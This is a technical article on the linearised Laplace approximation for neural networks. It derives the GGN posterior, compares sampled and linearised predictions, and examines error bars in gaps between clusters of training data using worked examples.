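# Linearised Laplace approximation and in-between uncertainty in neural networks

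## The Laplace approximation for a trained network

The Laplace approximation puts error bars on the predictions of a trained neural network. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, which gives one prediction per input and no indication of how far to trust it. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values. The result is a Bayesian neural network, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. A user can compute the resulting spread of predictions either by running the original network with sampled weights or by replacing the network with its first-order expansion in the weights. The second option is the linearised Laplace method. Its error bars often widen in gaps between clusters of training data, where some popular alternatives give error bars as narrow as those beside the data.

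### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tests the linearised method on such gaps, using the standard regression set-up. The training set $\mathcal{D}$ contains $N$ pairs of inputs $x_n$ and targets $y_n$. The network outputs $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all $P$ weights, including biases.

Three distributions matter. The likelihood is the probability of the observed targets given the weights. Here each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the same at every input. The prior is a distribution over the weights before any data arrive, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\tau$ for each weight. The number $\tau$ is the prior precision, and a large value holds the weights close to zero. The posterior is the distribution over the weights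 given the data, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to the likelihood times the prior:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-L(\theta)}, \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(y_n - f_\theta(x_n)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\tau}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{const.}$$

The function $L$ is also a common training loss, squared error plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Minimising it finds the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate and written $\hat\theta$ below. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Laplace Redux* that anyone who has trained a network with weight decay therefore already has the centre of the Gaussian. The exact posterior also requires $Z$, an integral of $e^{-L}$ over all $P$ weights, which can be computed only for the smallest networks.

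In practice, trained weights match the MAP estimate less closely than the algebra implies. Optimisers usually stop near a minimum rather than at one, and many published networks were trained with weight decay that matches no particular prior. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) still uses the pretrained weights in place of the MAP estimate and describes this as common practice.

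### Noise in the data and doubt about the weights

A prediction can be uncertain because the targets are noisy. If two measurements at the same input give different values, the next one can't be predicted exactly, however much training data there is. In the set-up above, this noise contributes a variance of $\sigma^2$ at every input.

It can also be uncertain because the data leave the weights undetermined. Many different weight vectors may fit the training points equally well and still disagree at some new input. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, a paper from 1991, pointed out that this happens even with noise-free data: the trouble then is too little data, not bad data. Unlike noise, this second kind of uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate, and it varies from input to input. The literature calls the two kinds aleatoric and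 epistemic. For a network with Gaussian noise the variances add:

$$\text{variance of a new target at } x = \sigma^2 + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\bigl(f_\theta(x)\bigr).$$

The second term is the predictive variance due to the weights. Since $\sigma^2$ is assumed constant, whether the error bars widen in a gap depends only on this term.

### From the log posterior to a Gaussian

To get that term one needs a usable stand-in for the posterior. The Laplace approximation obtains it by expanding $L$ to second order around the MAP estimate:

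$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \nabla L(\hat\theta)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the $P \times P$ matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\hat\theta$. It measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the weights move away from their trained values. At a minimum the gradient $\nabla L(\hat\theta)$ is zero, so the middle term drops out. Negating and exponentiating what remains gives

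$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\Bigr),$$

which is the shape of a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma = H^{-1}$. This Gaussian is the Laplace posterior. Directions in which the loss rises steeply get a small variance, and directions in which it hardly changes get a large one. The integral of a Gaussian has a closed form, so the same step also yields an estimate of the missing constant, $Z \approx e^{-L(\hat\theta)}(2\pi)^{P/2}\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$.

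For example, the model $f_\theta(x) = \theta x$ has a single weight. With noise standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, prior precision $\tau = 1$, and two observations at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, the second derivative of $L$ is $(1^2 + 2^2)/0.01 + 1 = 501$. The standard deviation of the weight therefore falls from 1 under the prior to $1/\sqrt{501} \approx 0.045$. At $x = 10$, the remaining uncertainty in the weight gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.45, more than four times that of the noise.

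The Laplace posterior is exact in that example because $L$ is quadratic. For a neural network it is only approximate, because the Gaussian comes from truncating the expansion. The true posterior may be skewed or have many separate peaks, in which case the approximation describes only one peak. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, note that the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinitely wide networks, but that no general theory guarantees it describes the whole posterior accurately outside such idealised cases. Classical theory assumes that the data determine every parameter, and networks with more weights than data points badly violate this assumption. Raha and colleagues therefore treat the Laplace posterior as a local description of uncertainty around one trained solution, which seems the right way to interpret everything built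 on it.

### The Hessian and the term that the GGN drops

The Hessian of a network's loss has two parts that behave very differently. Write $J(x)$ for the Jacobian, the row of derivatives of the output at input $x$ with respect to all $P$ weights, evaluated at $\hat\theta$. Differentiating $L$ twice gives

$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} J(x_n)^\top J(x_n)}_{\text{first derivatives only}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n}\bigl(y_n - f_{\hat\theta}(x_n)\bigr)\,\nabla^2_\theta f_{\hat\theta}(x_n)}_{\text{residual} \,\times\, \text{curvature of the network}} \;+\; \tau I .$$

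The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is the first sum. The approximation omits the second sum, which takes a lot of computation because it contains the network's second derivatives.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, examine the usual justifications for dropping the term that the GGN omits from the Hessian. The term vanishes if every residual is zero, but a network that fits noisy targets perfectly has overfitted. It also vanishes if the network is linear in its weights, which real networks are not. Immer and colleagues conclude that using the GGN replaces the network with its linear expansion around $\hat\theta$, whether or not the user intended it. For that linear model, the GGN is the exact Hessian.

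There is a second reason to prefer the GGN, besides cost. A covariance matrix must not assign a negative variance to any direction, so the matrix to be inverted has to be positive definite. Take any direction $v$ in weight space. Each term of the GGN contributes

$$v^\top J(x_n)^\top J(x_n)\, v = \bigl(J(x_n)\,v\bigr)^2 \ge 0,$$

so the sum can never be negative, which is what positive semi-definite means. Adding the prior term $\tau I$ lifts every direction by at least $\tau$ and makes the total strictly positive. As Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, observe, this holds at any weight setting, not just at an exact minimum.

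The full Hessian is not guaranteed to be positive definite. One example is a "network" that multiplies two weights, $f = ab$, with a single target of 1. At $a = b = 0$, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the Jacobian is zero, the residual is 1, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 101 and −99. Inverting it would give one direction a negative variance. A well-trained network would have moved off this saddle, but smaller negative eigenvalues can remain if training stops before reaching a minimum. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the lack of positive definiteness as one reason practitioners often choose the GGN.

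With the GGN in place, the covariance of the Laplace posterior for regression is

$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)^\top J(x_n) + \tau I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

Readers who check this against Foong and colleagues will find a minus sign in front of the inverse. It is a slip. Their general formula, one line earlier, correctly has a minus sign because it uses the Hessian of the log posterior, which is negative at a peak. The Gauss-Newton expression already has the sign flipped, and a second minus would make every variance negative. Raha and colleagues print the matrix correctly for the same set-up. (*Laplace Redux* has sign slips of its own, in its expanded Hessian and in its definition of the GGN.)

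With a single output, the sum over data in the formula has rank at most $N$. A network with 151 weights and 100 training points therefore has at least 51 directions in weight space along which the data add no curvature, and the posterior variance along them equals the prior variance $1/\tau$. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) bases its method on this split between directions that change the network's outputs on the data and directions that do not. The trained weights also do not determine the width of the Gaussian. The MAP estimate depends on $\sigma$ and $\tau$ only through the product $\sigma^2\tau$, while the covariance is proportional to $\sigma^2$ once that product is fixed, so two users with identical networks can report very different error bars if they choose different values of $\sigma$.

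For other likelihoods, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output replaces the factor $1/\sigma^2$. In binary classification, this curvature is $p_n(1-p_n)$, where $p_n$ is the predicted probability for input $x_n$, so confidently classified training points add almost nothing to the GGN. Miani notes that for the common likelihoods, including these two, the GGN equals the Fisher information matrix, and many papers use the names interchangeably.

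Computing the GGN takes one backward pass per training point for a network with one output. The bottleneck is storing and inverting the matrix, since storage grows with $P^2$ and inversion time with $P^3$. A network with one input and a hidden layer of 50 units, the size that Foong and colleagues use, has 151 weights, and $151^3$ is about 3.4 million. A second hidden layer of 50 raises the count to 2,701 weights and the cube to 20 billion. Either matrix is easy to invert. At a million weights, the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, which take four terabytes in single precision, and the cube is $10^{18}$. Larger networks therefore need a simpler covariance structure, such as a diagonal or Kronecker-factored one.

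### From 1774 to the revival of 2018

Laplace introduced the underlying method in 1774, as *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recounts. Denker and LeCun applied it to neural networks at AT&T Bell Laboratories while working on a handwritten digit recogniser. They expanded the loss to second order, used the expansion to obtain a Gaussian over the weights, and computed an error bar for each output. Their formula takes the squared derivative of the output with respect to each weight, divides it by the scaled curvature of the loss in that weight, and sums the results over all weights. This combines a diagonal covariance with a linear expansion of the output, so their method already contained the ingredients of the linearised Laplace approximation.

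MacKay (1992) developed the approach into a general framework in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. The framework provides error bars on weights and outputs, and a way to compare models using the constant $Z$, which MacKay called the evidence. Comparing models by their evidence penalises needlessly flexible ones and requires no held-out data.

The method then became harder to use as networks grew, because the Hessian required too much computation. It returned around 2018, when Ritter, Botev and Barber, in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, took a Kronecker-factored curvature approximation from research on optimisers and applied it to already trained networks without changing the training procedure. In *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018), they used it to help networks learn a sequence of tasks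 without losing the earlier ones. Foong and colleagues introduced the linearised version in 2019. Daxberger and colleagues released a PyTorch library in 2021 that made most variants available in a few lines of code, and Weber and colleagues released a similar library for JAX, another programming framework, in 2025.

### How to score an error bar

Comparisons of these methods rest on a handful of measures, and they do not all reward the same thing.

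The test log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the target that actually occurred, averaged over held-out points. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, noise included, it is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

The last term is where overconfidence gets expensive. An error of one predictive standard deviation costs half a nat, an error of three costs 4.5, and an error of ten costs 50. Suppose one model predicts with $s = 0.1$ and another with $s = 1$, both with the same mean:

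| Actual error | Log-likelihood with $s = 0.1$ | Log-likelihood with $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | −0.92 |
| 1 | −48.6 | −1.42 |

Error bars that are ten times too wide lower the expected Gaussian log-likelihood by 1.8 nats per test point, while error bars that are ten times too narrow lower it by 47. If two models' error bars differ by a factor of ten and each model is correct for some of the points, the narrower model scores better on average only if the wider one is correct for fewer than about one point in 27. This asymmetry explains how Foong and colleagues could find differences of dozens or hundreds of nats between methods on a test set taken from a gap, since an error of 20 predictive standard deviations lowers a point's log-likelihood by 200 nats. Log-likelihood mixes accuracy with calibration, and its absolute value depends on the units of the target, so only differences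 on the same data are meaningful.

For classifiers the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the test predictions into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, meaning the probability given to the predicted class, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N_{\text{test}}}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

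If a model gives 90% confidence to a hundred predictions and 70 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.2. The best possible ECE is zero, but a useless classifier that assigns every input the overall class frequencies also scores near zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

Interval coverage, the regression counterpart, is the share of test targets that fall inside the predicted intervals, so 95% intervals should contain about 95% of the targets. Raha and colleagues use it to test their approximations. An average over the whole test set can hide low coverage in a gap between training points. If 90% of the test points lie near the training data and have 98% coverage, while the other 10% lie in a gap and have 68% coverage, the overall coverage is still 95%.

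The last measure is for out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data. The model's uncertainty serves as each input's score, and the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. If variance is the score, a method can therefore do very well on this measure even when every variance is wrong by a factor of a hundred, which makes its error bars wrong by a factor of ten.

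## Two ways to predict from the same Gaussian

The Laplace posterior is a distribution over weights, but users of a network need a distribution over its outputs. Foong and colleagues compare two ways to get the second from the first, which they call Sampled Laplace and Linearised Laplace. Both use the same Gaussian, with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and differ only in the function that converts weights into predictions.

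Sampled Laplace keeps the trained network. One draws $S$ weight vectors $\theta_s$ from the Gaussian, runs the network with each of them, and averages the resulting predictive densities:

$$p_{\text{sampled}}(y \mid x) = \int p\bigl(y \mid f_\theta(x)\bigr)\, \mathcal{N}(\theta;\hat\theta,\Sigma)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\bigl(y \mid f_{\theta_s}(x)\bigr).$$

For regression, the average is a mixture of $S$ Gaussians, each centred on the output of one sampled network with standard deviation $\sigma$. The output is non-linear in the weights, so this mixture can be skewed or have several peaks, and its mean may differ from the trained network's output.

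Linearised Laplace evaluates the same integral with the network's first-order expansion in place of the network:

$$f^{\text{lin}}_\theta(x) = f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)(\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad p_{\text{lin}}(y \mid x) = \int p\bigl(y \mid f^{\text{lin}}_\theta(x)\bigr)\, \mathcal{N}(\theta;\hat\theta,\Sigma)\, d\theta .$$

The expansion is linear in the weights only. The Jacobian $J(x)$ still depends on $x$ through every layer, so the error bars can widen and narrow as $x$ changes.

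Other papers use different names for the two methods. Immer and colleagues call the sampled version the "BNN predictive" and the linearised one the "GLM predictive", after Bayesian neural networks and generalised linear models. Weber and colleagues call them the nonlinear and linear "pushforward". *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also says the main difference is how one computes predictions from a shared Gaussian.

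Immer and colleagues argue that when the covariance comes from the GGN, one should predict with the linearised model, because that is the model the covariance belongs to. This holds even though linearising seems to add an unnecessary approximation to an already approximate Gaussian. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the same reason for linearising.

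For regression, the linearised model's exact posterior is the same Gaussian, with mean $\hat\theta$ and the GGN covariance. This is because the linearised model's loss is quadratic and has its minimum at $\hat\theta$. The network and its expansion have the same outputs and first derivatives there, so their losses have the same gradient, which is zero if training reached a minimum. If training stopped early, the linearised model's optimum is not at $\hat\theta$. Immer and colleagues suggest finding that optimum as a refinement. The problem is convex and takes a single step to solve when the noise is Gaussian, but they did this only on small problems because it requires keeping the Jacobians of all training points in memory.

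Consistency does not guarantee good predictions, though. Far from $\hat\theta$ the linear model may be a poor stand-in for the network.

### Mean and variance in closed form

Write $\delta = \theta - \hat\theta$, which has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ under the Laplace posterior. The linearised output is $f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)\delta$. Its mean is $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$, since $J(x)\delta$ averages to zero, and its variance is

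$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J(x)\,\delta\delta^\top J(x)^\top\bigr] = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top .$$

A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian. Adding the independent observation noise gives the whole predictive distribution without any sampling:

$$p_{\text{lin}}(y \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\bigl(y;\; f_{\hat\theta}(x),\; \sigma^2 + J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\bigr).$$

So linearised Laplace leaves a regression network's point predictions, and their average error, exactly as they were. It only adds error bars.

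To see where the variance comes from, split $\Sigma$ into its eigenvectors $v_i$ with variances $s_i^2$:

$$J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top = \sum_i s_i^2\,\bigl(J(x)\,v_i\bigr)^2 .$$

A direction in weight space widens the error bar at $x$ only if the data leave the weights uncertain in that direction and moving them that way changes the output at $x$. The same calculation for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ gives the covariance $J(x)\Sigma J(x')^\top$, so errors at inputs with similar Jacobians tend to be positively correlated.

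Statisticians know this formula as the delta method, and *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) traces it to work on error propagation by Cotes in 1722, Lambert in 1765 and Gauss in 1823. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) credits MacKay's 1992 work with proposing the first-order expansion for prediction, although Denker and LeCun had already used one. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (November 2026) still uses the formula, pairing the GGN covariance with the linearised prediction.

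Linearising need not take more computation than sampling. With a full covariance matrix, each draw of the weights takes on the order of $P^2$ operations, and so does the closed-form variance of one output. Sampling needs many draws, while the closed form needs one evaluation per input. The closed form takes more computation for classifiers, because the Jacobian has one row per class.

### Class probabilities and the probit approximation

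The sigmoid (for two classes) or softmax (for more) turns a classifier's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Linearising makes the logits Gaussian. A two-class classifier has one logit, with mean $m = f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and variance $s^2 = J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top$. The predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid over this Gaussian, an integral with no closed form.

The usual shortcut replaces the sigmoid with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The factor $\sqrt{\pi/8}$ gives both curves the same slope at zero. Averaging $\Phi$ over a Gaussian yields another $\Phi$ with a rescaled argument, and switching back to the sigmoid gives

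$$p(y=1 \mid x) \approx \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

A logit of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95% if we ignore uncertainty about the weights. With $s^2 = 1$ the formula gives 93%, and with $s^2 = 10$ it gives 79%. More variance moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same.

With more than two classes, *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2021) divides each class's logit by its own factor $\sqrt{1+\pi s_c^2/8}$ before applying the softmax. If all logits at an input have the same variance, the class boundaries remain exactly those of the MAP network. The paper states this as a general result, but it can fail when the variances differ. For example, if two classes have logits 2 and 1 with variances 10 and 0, the scaled logits are 0.90 and 1, and the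 predicted class flips. The library by Weber and colleagues offers several alternatives, including a formula based on the variance of the difference between two logits. The simplest is to draw logits from their Gaussian and average the softmax outputs, which is accurate given enough draws and still needs no further runs of the network.

### The equivalent Gaussian process

One can also describe the linearised model without mentioning weights. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, specify it completely. If the weights follow the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, \tau^{-1}I)$, the linearised network is a Gaussian process with

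$$m(x) = f_{\hat\theta}(x) - J(x)\,\hat\theta, \qquad k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,J(x)\,J(x')^\top .$$

The kernel is $1/\tau$ times the neural tangent kernel at the trained weights, which is standard in the theory of wide networks. Two inputs count as similar if changes to the weights move their outputs together.

Conditioning on the training data gives the posterior. Its mean is the trained network's output again, provided that $\hat\theta$ is an exact minimum. The variance, which Immer and colleagues derive for general likelihoods, is for regression

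$$J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top = k(x,x) - k_x^\top\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k_x ,$$

where $K$ is the $N \times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs and $k_x$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The right-hand side starts from the prior variance at $x$ and subtracts what the data explain. The reduction is large if the Jacobian at $x$ resembles a combination of the Jacobians at the training points, and this decides whether the error bars widen in a gap.

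Computing the left side of the equation requires inverting a $P \times P$ matrix, while the right side, the kernel form, requires inverting an $N \times N$ one. For a network with 2,701 weights and 100 training points, the kernel form takes far less computation. For large datasets, Immer and colleagues keep only $M$ of the $N$ training points. This subtracts too little variance, so they compensate by raising the prior precision by a factor of about $N/M$. They report that as few as 50 points improved on the plain MAP network in their image classification tests.

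### What linearising removes

The difference between the two predictions begins with the second-order term of the expansion. Let $F(x)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the output at $x$ with respect to the weights. This is the curvature of the network itself, not of the loss. Then

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta .$$

A change of variables turns the quadratic term into a sum of independent pieces, $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i z_i^2$, where each $z_i$ is a standard normal variable and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F\Sigma$. Each $z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2. The quadratic term therefore has mean $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i$ and variance $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. It is uncorrelated with the linear term, because their covariance contains only third moments, which vanish for a Gaussian centred on zero. In terms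 of traces,

$$\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)] \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(F\Sigma), \qquad \operatorname{Var}[f_\theta(x)] \approx J\Sigma J^\top + \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\bigl((F\Sigma)^2\bigr).$$

Sampling therefore moves the mean above or below the trained network's output, and to this order it can only increase the variance. Linearising the network removes both the shift in the mean and the added variance.

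The two methods nearly agree when the posterior is narrow and differ more as it widens. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by ten increases the linearised variance and the shift in the mean tenfold, but increases the extra variance a hundredfold.

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, use the same expansion where the variances are meant to be small. They study the prior over weight updates in low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large model by adding a product of two thin matrices to its frozen weights. The entries of the update are uncorrelated and share one variance $\nu$, so the mean shifts by $\tfrac12\nu\operatorname{tr}F$. They drop the extra variance because it is of order $\nu^2$. Dropping it is not safe with a Laplace posterior, which keeps the full prior variance in every direction the training data leave undetermined.

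A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer, so the entries of $F$ for pairs of weights in the same layer are zero almost everywhere. To second order, the shift in the mean therefore comes entirely from posterior correlations between weights in different layers.

### A network with two weights

The model $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$ is small enough to check everything by hand. Take one observation, $y = 1$ at $x = 1$, with noise standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ and prior precision $\tau = 0.1$. The loss is

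$$L = 50\,(1-w_1w_2)^2 + 0.05\,(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

and it has a minimum at $w_1 = w_2 = \sqrt{0.999}$, where the network's output at $x=1$ is 0.999. (Flipping both signs gives a second minimum with the same function.) The Jacobian at $x = 1$ is $(w_2, w_1)$, almost exactly $(1,1)$. One data point adds curvature in one direction only:

- Along $(1,1)$, where both weights grow together, the curvature is about 200, so the posterior variance is 0.005.
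- Along $(1,-1)$, where one weight grows as the other shrinks, only the prior contributes. The curvature is 0.1 and the variance is 10.

The Jacobian has no component along $(1,-1)$, so the large variance in that direction does not affect the linearised Laplace prediction. The predicted function value has mean 1.0 and variance $2 \times 0.005 = 0.01$, so its standard deviation is 0.1. The standard deviation for a new noisy target is 0.14. The Gaussian process form gives the same function variance, since the kernel at $x=1$ is $2/0.1 = 20$ and the posterior variance is $20 - 20^2/20.01 \approx 0.01$.

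For sampled Laplace, the output Hessian $F$ has eigenvalue $1$ along $(1,1)$ and $-1$ along $(1,-1)$. The mean shifts by $\tfrac12(0.005 - 10) \approx -5$, and the variance grows by $\tfrac12(0.005^2 + 10^2) \approx 50$. Both expressions are exact here because the output is quadratic in the weights. At the training input with target 1, sampled Laplace predicts a mean of $-4.0$ with a standard deviation of 7.1.

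For example, a draw one standard deviation from $(1,1)$ along $(1,-1)$ has weights of about $(3.24, -1.24)$, whose product gives a slope of $-4$. With the first weight at 3.24, the second would have to be about 0.31 to stay on the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$, where the network fits the data point. But the Gaussian spreads its samples along the tangent to that curve, so about 65% of the sampled networks slope downwards, even though a slope of 1 fits the only observation.

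The GGN accounts for part of the problem. At the minimum, the gradients of the data and prior terms cancel, which requires the residual divided by $\sigma^2$ to equal $\tau$. The curvature term that the GGN omits is therefore as large as the prior's contribution, even though the residual is only 0.001. Restoring it doubles the curvature along $(1,-1)$ to 0.2 and halves the variance to 5. Sampling from the Gaussian with the exact Hessian still gives a mean of $-1.5$ and a standard deviation of 3.5.

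We can also compute the true answer for this model, because the product of two independent Gaussian variables has a known density. The table gives the function's mean and standard deviation at $x=1$, without observation noise.

| Distribution over the weights | Linearised: mean, s.d. | Original network: mean, s.d. |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, GGN covariance | 1.0, 0.10 | −4.0, 7.1 |
| Gaussian, exact Hessian | 1.0, 0.10 | −1.5, 3.5 |
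| Gaussian, diagonal of the GGN | 1.0, 0.14 | 1.0, 0.14 |
| Exact posterior | – | 1.0, 0.10 |

Linearised Laplace almost reproduces the exact posterior, but this example is an easy case because one observation fixes the slope and therefore the entire function. In a larger network, moving the weights in a direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged may still change the output at other inputs. If this change comes only from second-order terms, linearised Laplace assigns it no variance, and its error bars at those inputs are too narrow.

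The bottom Gaussian in the table comes from adding the prior precision to only the diagonal of the GGN, then inverting. Each weight then has a variance of 0.01, and the two weights are uncorrelated. Ignoring the trade-off between the weights makes the linearised variance twice as large as it should be and makes the two predictions agree. A worse approximation to the posterior can therefore make sampled Laplace look much better.

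In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) start from a nearly identical network, $w_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_2x)$, and use it to develop a general explanation of underfitting. In *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines*, Saiapin and Batselier (2026) study a larger, related regression model that multiplies several groups of weights together, with one group per input dimension. Its exact Hessian has the same structure as in the two-weight case, with the residual appearing only in blocks that mix different groups.

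On four standard regression datasets, Saiapin and Batselier found that linearised Laplace consistently gave a better test log-likelihood than sampled Laplace. They attribute this to the mismatch between a GGN posterior and the original model. But their plots for this comparison suggest that they used the full Hessian, because the threshold below which they discard eigenvalues before inversion is given relative to the full Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If so, the mismatch can't be the whole explanation, just as using the exact Hessian doesn't fix sampling with two weights.

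In a small experiment by Weber and colleagues, the difference between linearised and sampled Laplace depended strongly on which weights were random. They trained a tanh network on noisy samples of a sine wave and scored both kinds of prediction under four ways of tuning the prior precision and, in some cases, the noise level. With a full covariance over all weights, linearised Laplace scored better by 0.7 to 3.5 nats. With a Gaussian over the last layer only, its advantage was 0.07 to 0.30 nats. In theory this advantage should be zero, because a network's raw output is linear in its last-layer weights. The remaining difference is presumably due to the finite number of samples and separate tuning. With a diagonal covariance, sampled Laplace scored better in two of the four cases.

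*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports sampled and linearised baselines for image classification, both with a last-layer covariance. The last-layer result implies that these baselines share the same Gaussian over the logits, so any difference between them must come from sampling error or from the conversion of logits into probabilities.

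## In-between uncertainty and the posteriors that can express it

In-between uncertainty is higher predictive variance in a region without data that lies between regions with data. If a network is trained on inputs near −2 and near 2, its error bars should be narrow at both clusters and wider around zero. In extrapolation, the new input, say 5, has training points on one side only. In a one-dimensional test by Foong and colleagues, mean-field variational inference produced wide error bars when extrapolating beyond two clusters of data, but not between them. That method gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, then adjusts the means and variances to bring the whole distribution as close as possible to the posterior.

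Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, name spatio-temporal measurements and hyperparameter search as applications that often need predictions between observed points. When the input has many dimensions, the region enclosed by the data may fill little of the space, so the problem of in-between uncertainty is clearest in regression with few input dimensions.

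### What calibration means in a gap

Calibration compares stated uncertainty with actual errors, and a gap supplies no errors to compare. Researchers get around this in two ways.

One way to test in-between uncertainty is to create a gap artificially by holding out the points in some region, training on the rest and scoring the predictions on the held-out points, as in the gap splits. This gives real errors, but they are far from independent. If the true function bends upwards in the gap, the predictions there all miss on the same side, so a thousand held-out points from one gap may be little more informative than a handful.

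The other way to assess in-between error bars is to compare them with those of the exact posterior, or a close approximation to it. For small networks, the reference is usually Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method. For wide networks, it can be the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its hidden layers widen. Foong, Burt and colleagues define an overconfidence ratio at each input as the reference standard deviation divided by the approximate one, so a ratio of 10 means the error bars are ten times too narrow. This comparison requires no targets in the gap, but it only measures how well a method approximates the chosen model's posterior. If the prior favours functions smoother than the true one, even the exact posterior will be overconfident in the gap, and so will a faithful approximation.

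Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, prefers to judge an approximation by how useful it is on held-out data in a given task. The two standards can lead to different conclusions, which explains part of the dispute about deep networks described below.

A gap does not always justify wider error bars. Take a straight line $f = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x$, ten observations at each of $x=-2$ and $x=2$, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and unit prior variances. The variance of the fitted line is

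$$\frac{1}{2001} + \frac{x^2}{8001},$$

so its standard deviation is 0.032 at the data and only 0.022 in the middle of the gap. If the truth really is a line, this is correct, because all twenty points help to fix its height at the midpoint.

Foong, Burt and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it by checking what exact inference does in a neural network. They used two clusters of points in two dimensions and a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. HMC and the limiting Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable error bars, which were much wider between the clusters than at them. So if a method shows no in-between uncertainty with these priors, its approximation is the cause.

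The exact predictive distribution in a gap may also have a shape that no single Gaussian can reproduce. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, restrict the inner-layer weights to a discrete set of values, which lets them write the exact predictive distribution as a mixture of Gaussians. They find distinct weight settings that all fit the training data well but produce separate peaks in the predictive distribution. Linearised Laplace for regression always predicts a single peak, so here it can at best match the overall width of the exact distribution.

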